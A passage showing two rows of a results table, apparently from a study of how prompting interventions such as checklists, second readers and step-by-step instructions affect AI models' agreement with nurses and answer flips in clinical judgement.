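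| 9. Urgency before diagnosis, checklists, follow-up questions, second readers | Proposals and simulations | Unknown | Plausible | Probably higher for checklists |
| 10. Step-by-step instructions | Lowered agreement with nurses in five of five models | Raised flips in four | Untested | Extreme in one model |
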